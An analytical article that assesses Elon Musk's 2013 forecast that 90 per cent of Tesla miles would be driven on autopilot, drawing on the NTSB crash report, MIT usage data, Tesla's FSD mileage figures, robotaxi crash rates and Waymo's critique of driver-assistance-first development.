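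The trip had lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). In those 37 minutes the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 per cent of the time. The longest it went without detecting them was nearly six minutes. The car displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. It never sounded the second, louder chime.

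Tesla had not designed Autopilot for crossing traffic, and nothing in the car's data suggests that it detected the lorry. Autopilot did not slow the car or sound a warning. The driver did not react either, although the road was straight, the weather was clear, and he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the lorry and respond. His last recorded action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash.

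The driver began on State Road 24, a two-lane road with no central divider, where he had his cruising speed set to 70 mph for almost 29 minutes. The crash happened on US-27A, a divided road with junctions and private driveways. Neither is a limited-access highway. Autopilot was engaged for 90 per cent of the trip's duration, but if the manual's rule about entry and exit ramps is applied, Autopilot was not meant to be used on any of it. Hart, the NTSB member, thought US-27A was "arguably a highway", and the manual's other wording might allow Autopilot on that part of the trip. None of the trip was unsupervised driving on any definition.

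The NTSB blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to his overreliance on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. Investigators could not establish why he was not watching the road. They found no sign that he was tired, drunk or using a phone or laptop, but the crash had damaged his phone and one of his laptops too badly for them to be sure.

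One trip doesn't show how much Autopilot drove on average, and this one is known only because of how it ended. It does show that a driver could reach 90 per cent with the 2016 system on ordinary roads while the car still depended on him as much as before. He still had to watch for whatever the car could not detect. People are bad at this, as the NTSB noted from earlier research, because it demands constant attention but almost never any action. Using Autopilot for a larger share of the driving probably makes it harder, since the driver has even less to do.

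The NTSB recommended that carmakers prevent such systems from running outside the conditions they were designed for. If Tesla's software had enforced the manual's rule about ramps, Autopilot would have been engaged for none of this trip instead of 90 per cent of it. Some of the Autopilot miles Musk counted in 2016 came from roads like these, though Tesla did not say how many.

### Driving with nobody watching

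For customers' cars the unsupervised share was zero, because Autopilot was a Level 2 system on every road.

The MIT data suggest that drivers had practical as well as legal reasons to keep watch. The volunteers drove about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, and the researchers examined 18,928 occasions when it disengaged, or one every six miles. They classed 8,729 of these as "tricky situations", or one every 13 miles. That rate does not measure how often Autopilot failed, because drivers initiated most disengagements, often for planned manoeuvres, and Rei noted that in about nine tenths of the tricky situations the driver had acted before any problem developed. Autopilot might have coped with many of them, but the drivers were evidently unwilling to wait and see. At the same rate, somebody who travelled 3,500 miles a year on Autopilot would have faced about 270 such situations annually.

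No other carmaker was selling unsupervised driving either. Fridman and colleagues wrote in November 2017 that no system on sale had fully solved the main problems of autonomous driving, even in restricted conditions. Yet della Cava reported that nearly 23 per cent of respondents to another survey by the MIT group thought they could already buy a self-driving car.

Tesla added to the confusion in late 2016 by releasing a video of a car driving itself and claiming that the software merely needed fine-tuning, according to Fortune. The magazine also reported that the video is no longer up and that a lead engineer has since given evidence about it in court. Even taken at face value, a video of one drive could not show what share of miles the car could manage. Anderson had made a similar point in May, when he called it "easy to do a demo on a ten mile stretch of road" and said that covering every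 situation reliably was enormously harder.

### The case for partial credit

Musk deserves some credit for the timing. Automatic steering reached Tesla's customers 25 months after the forecast, almost a year before the deadline, and owners had driven roughly 200 million miles on it by the end of the three years. The forecast would look good if he had said "most highway miles, with the driver watching".

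The forecast was wrong about the 90 per cent. Across the whole fleet, or the whole country, the actual share was about 30 per cent on the two readings of the forecast that allow a supervisor, and zero on the third reading.

At least one published list of Musk's predictions marks the 2013 forecast as not met. It adds the word "autonomously" in brackets to his quote, which makes the forecast sound like a promise of unsupervised driving. The same list does not mark as failed his October 2014 remark that 90 per cent of miles could be "on auto" the following year, and notes only that Autopilot came out for highways in October 2015. This difference is hard to justify, because the later remark gave the same share of miles and less time to reach it.

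## What became of the 90 per cent target after 2016

Musk stopped talking about 90 per cent well before his three-year deadline. In 2013 he had called full autonomy "a bridge too far", but in October 2015, the month Autosteer reached customers, he said Tesla would have a car capable of it in "about three years, maybe a bit sooner". In December he shortened his estimate to about two years. In June 2016 he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said complete autonomy was less than two years away, though he expected regulators to need at least another year.

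The new target was much harder than the 90 per cent target because it required the car to drive even the difficult tenth of miles previously left to a human. Musk raised the target while owners were driving perhaps a quarter of their miles on Autopilot.

### Full autonomy, usually by next year

He has repeated the forecast most years since, in different forms. These five had deadlines that anyone could check:

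| Date | What Musk said Teslas would do | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Drive from Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2017 | Let the driver sleep at the wheel | About 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | Work as robotaxis, with over a million on the road | 2020 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Carry paying passengers unsupervised in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Opened on time, but with safety monitors |
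| July 2025 | Drive their owners unsupervised in some areas | End of 2025 | Missed |

The Austin forecast came closest to being right. Musk made it on a results call that Fortune (2025) transcribed, and the service opened on 22 June, as he had said it would. But the driving was still supervised, because a monitor with an emergency stop button sat in the front passenger seat of each car.

When he made the 2017 forecast, Musk also explained why 90 per cent was no longer the right sort of number. He was now talking about reliability, which his 2013 figure had left out. He said the hard part was not making the car work "99.9 percent of the time", because nobody would be comfortable falling asleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand times. Someone who made two trips a day in such a car would crash about every 16 months.

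In January 2026, Musk again made a forecast in terms of miles, telling investors that he expected "the vast majority of miles" to be autonomous, according to InsideEVs. Unlike his 2013 forecast, this one was about travel in general and cars that need no driver.

### How much owners use Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Ordinary streets had kept Hardware 1 far below 90 per cent of miles. In October 2020 Tesla gave a few customers a test version of software for those streets, and in November 2022 it offered the software to every North American owner who had paid for it. Tesla now sells the package as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to Tesla's *Article 39*, part of its case for approval in Europe, the cars take highway exits, respond to traffic lights, turn at junctions and go round roundabouts. The system is still Level 2, so the driver has to watch throughout.

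Tesla publishes mileage totals rather than an engaged share, but anyone can do the division. From January to October 2025, its North American customers drove 1.91 billion miles with the system engaged and 25.15 billion by hand:

1.91 / (1.91 + 25.15) = 7 per cent

The share was 9.5 per cent on highways and 2.8 per cent on local streets. These figures are somewhat too low because they include Full Self-Driving miles only from cars with Hardware 4, one of Tesla's newer computers.

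Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's figures from February 2026, which show 4.4 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged in the United States and Canada, and about 35.2 billion driven by hand. The figures cover 12 months, according to Teslarati (2026), and FSD accounted for 11 per cent of the total. It is unclear how Tesla counted miles driven on the older Autopilot. Tesla no longer listed Autopilot among the features of its manually driven cars, and if it left those miles out altogether, owners were using some form of automatic steering for more than 11 per cent of their driving.

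Use has grown quickly since then. The worldwide total had passed 10 billion miles by 4 May 2026, according to the Chinese car site 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (2026). By November it had reached 27.5 billion kilometres, or 17 billion miles, according to the same site's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). If both totals count the same thing, owners averaged about 38 million miles a day between those dates. Based on the February figures, North American Teslas were covering about 108 million miles a day. Even if all 38 million miles had been driven there, and the North American fleet had not grown, the engaged share would have been 35 per cent. The true figure must be lower, because Tesla also offers the system in China, Australia and several other countries.

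The fleet average is low mainly because most owners do not have the software. At the end of 2025, 1.1 million people had bought it or were subscribing, equal to about 12 per cent of all the cars Tesla had ever sold, according to Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time*. Teslarati puts the miles driven on it in 2025 at 4.25 billion, or roughly 3,900 for each of those people. Tesla says that its American fleet of over three million cars covers more than 30 billion miles a year, or about 10,000 miles per car. On these figures, typical paying users had the system on for a little under 40 per cent of their miles, not much more than the 36 per cent that MIT's volunteers recorded with Autopilot. This estimate is crude, because free trials inflate it and the growth in users during the year lowers it.

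Some enthusiasts use the system for all their driving. Basenor's *FSD Is Becoming a Personal Robotaxi for Real Owners* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, describes nine owners who drove no miles by hand in a week of June 2026. An account on X that tracks users had picked them because they had reached zero, so their results can't be used to estimate the average, but they are better evidence of what the cars can do. Tesla could easily find out how common such owners are, since it already calculates the share of miles that individual cars drive with the system engaged. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* explains that the company measures this share over 30 days and cuts each customer's premium accordingly, but it gives no average.

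### When Teslas reached 90 per cent

Teslas probably did reach the target if it meant the share of miles that could be driven on autopilot, which is the reading that best fits Musk's words. The earliest defensible date is six years late, in November 2022, when any North American owner willing to pay could use the system on most kinds of road. Even that date is generous, given how often drivers still had to step in two years later.

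A date around the end of 2024 is easier to defend. Tesla released version 13 of the software then, and credits it with a shift in where people used the system. The share of Full Self-Driving miles driven on ordinary streets rose from 27 per cent in early 2024 to 38 per cent in October 2025, which suggests that owners had come to trust the system away from highways. By mid-2026 some owners were going whole weeks without driving, and it is hard to argue that the available share was still below 90 per cent where Tesla offers the system. On this reading, the forecast was six to ten years late, depending on how well the car has to drive.

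The forecast has not come true under either of the other readings. Tesla's fleet drives far less than 90 per cent of its miles with autopilot engaged, and customers' cars still drive no miles unsupervised.

### Robotaxis in Texas and Florida

Tesla's cars drive unsupervised only in its own robotaxi service, which uses a version of the same software. In January 2026 the company began removing the monitors from some cars in Austin. By November it was running cars without an onboard supervisor in eight metropolitan areas, five in Texas and three in Florida. Some of the service areas are small, such as the one in Tampa, which covers 24 square miles. In the San Francisco Bay Area each car still had a safety driver. Musk had said in January that he expected Tesla to be in dozens of major cities by the end of the year.

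Tesla's unsupervised mileage has grown fast from almost nothing. The company reported more than 380,000 miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), a million on 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and 3.3 million in late October.

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026) reports these as driverless miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* points out that Tesla did not say whether it had included supervised rides or testing. If all 10 million were unsupervised, the cars must have averaged about 160,000 miles a day since late October, more than three times their pace over the previous seven weeks. That is possible, because the number of Teslas registered for driverless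 use in Texas more than doubled in the same period and the service began running round the clock. But in July Tesla's paid miles were six times its unsupervised miles, so counting supervised miles would make a large difference.

North American Teslas cover about 40 billion miles a year, about 4,000 times the 10 million miles that the company's robotaxis have driven in total.

Tesla owners were still waiting for unsupervised driving when the end of 2025 passed. Musk's next target for it in customers' cars was no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Particle.news' *Tesla FSD Passes 10 Billion Miles With Consumer Autonomy Still Distant*. In October 2026 Tesla moved the target to 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reported that the company skipped a question about upgrades for cars with the older Hardware 3 computer.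 Tesla also said it might deliver its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to customers by the end of the year. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objected that buyers would have no way to use it.

### The last few per cent

In 2013 Musk said the last few per cent would be "incredibly hard". He was right, and his later forecasts would have been better if he had kept believing it. Tesla took about seven years to extend automatic steering from highways to ordinary streets with a driver watching, and four years later the driver still has to watch.

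Autopilot could already follow a clear, well-marked highway in 2015, but a Tesla owner still has to supervise the car there. The remaining difficulty was a small chance of a serious mistake on any road, which adding more kinds of road does nothing to reduce. The phrase "last few per cent" is therefore somewhat misleading, because it suggests that the work was finished on nine tenths of roads and only an awkward tenth remained.

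Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla's own figure for human drivers is a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate four times as high, even with safety monitors on board. The gap is probably smaller than that, because Tesla's "minor" collisions include ones nearly hard enough to set off an airbag, whereas robotaxi operators have to report much gentler bumps. Fourteen crashes is also a small sample, but nothing in these figures suggests that the cars were ready to drive alone.

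Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" in the first 380,000 unsupervised miles is weak evidence that its cars are safer than people. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has a major collision every 660,000 miles, which would give that driver a 56 per cent chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. To show that its cars are safer, Tesla would need to define "notable" and maintain a similar record over several million miles. Rare situations also continue to cause trouble. In October 2026 NHTSA was investigating allegations that the robotaxis ignored the lower speed limits around schools.

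### Waymo's "false summit"

Tesla's approach since 2014 has been to sell driver assistance, collect data from customers and improve the system until it needs no driver. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, thinks this is a mistake. In August 2026 its post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called improving a driver-assistance system into full autonomy a "false summit". The post argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because a human supervisor may deal with unfamiliar situations without noticing, and the developers then never find out what the car would have done.

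MIT's data on Autopilot support part of this, since its volunteers usually took over before any problem developed. Tesla learned from each of those takeovers that the driver was uneasy, but not whether the car would have crashed. A billion such miles may therefore contain less information about rare failures than one would expect.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes that the safety standards Waymo wants would favour a company with a long head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still produce a faster route. Tesla had already given European regulators a different account of Level 2, saying that it describes who is responsible for the driving, not how capable the system is. If so, a Level 2 system could become good enough to drive alone without being rebuilt.

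Musk has mostly answered Waymo by citing results. In October 2026, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week, and he declared the contest over. Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationwide, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). A better argument for Tesla is that its robotaxis grew out of a driver-assistance product and now carry passengers with nobody supervising on board, so the approach Waymo dismisses can get at least that far. It is still unclear whether that approach can produce a car that is safe enough at Waymo's scale.

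Tesla's confidence in its customers' driving data has proved less justified. Musk had said that safe unsupervised driving would require about 10 billion miles of this data, up from his earlier figure of 6 billion, as Electrek noted. Tesla passed 10 billion miles in May 2026, but its customers still had to watch the road that December.
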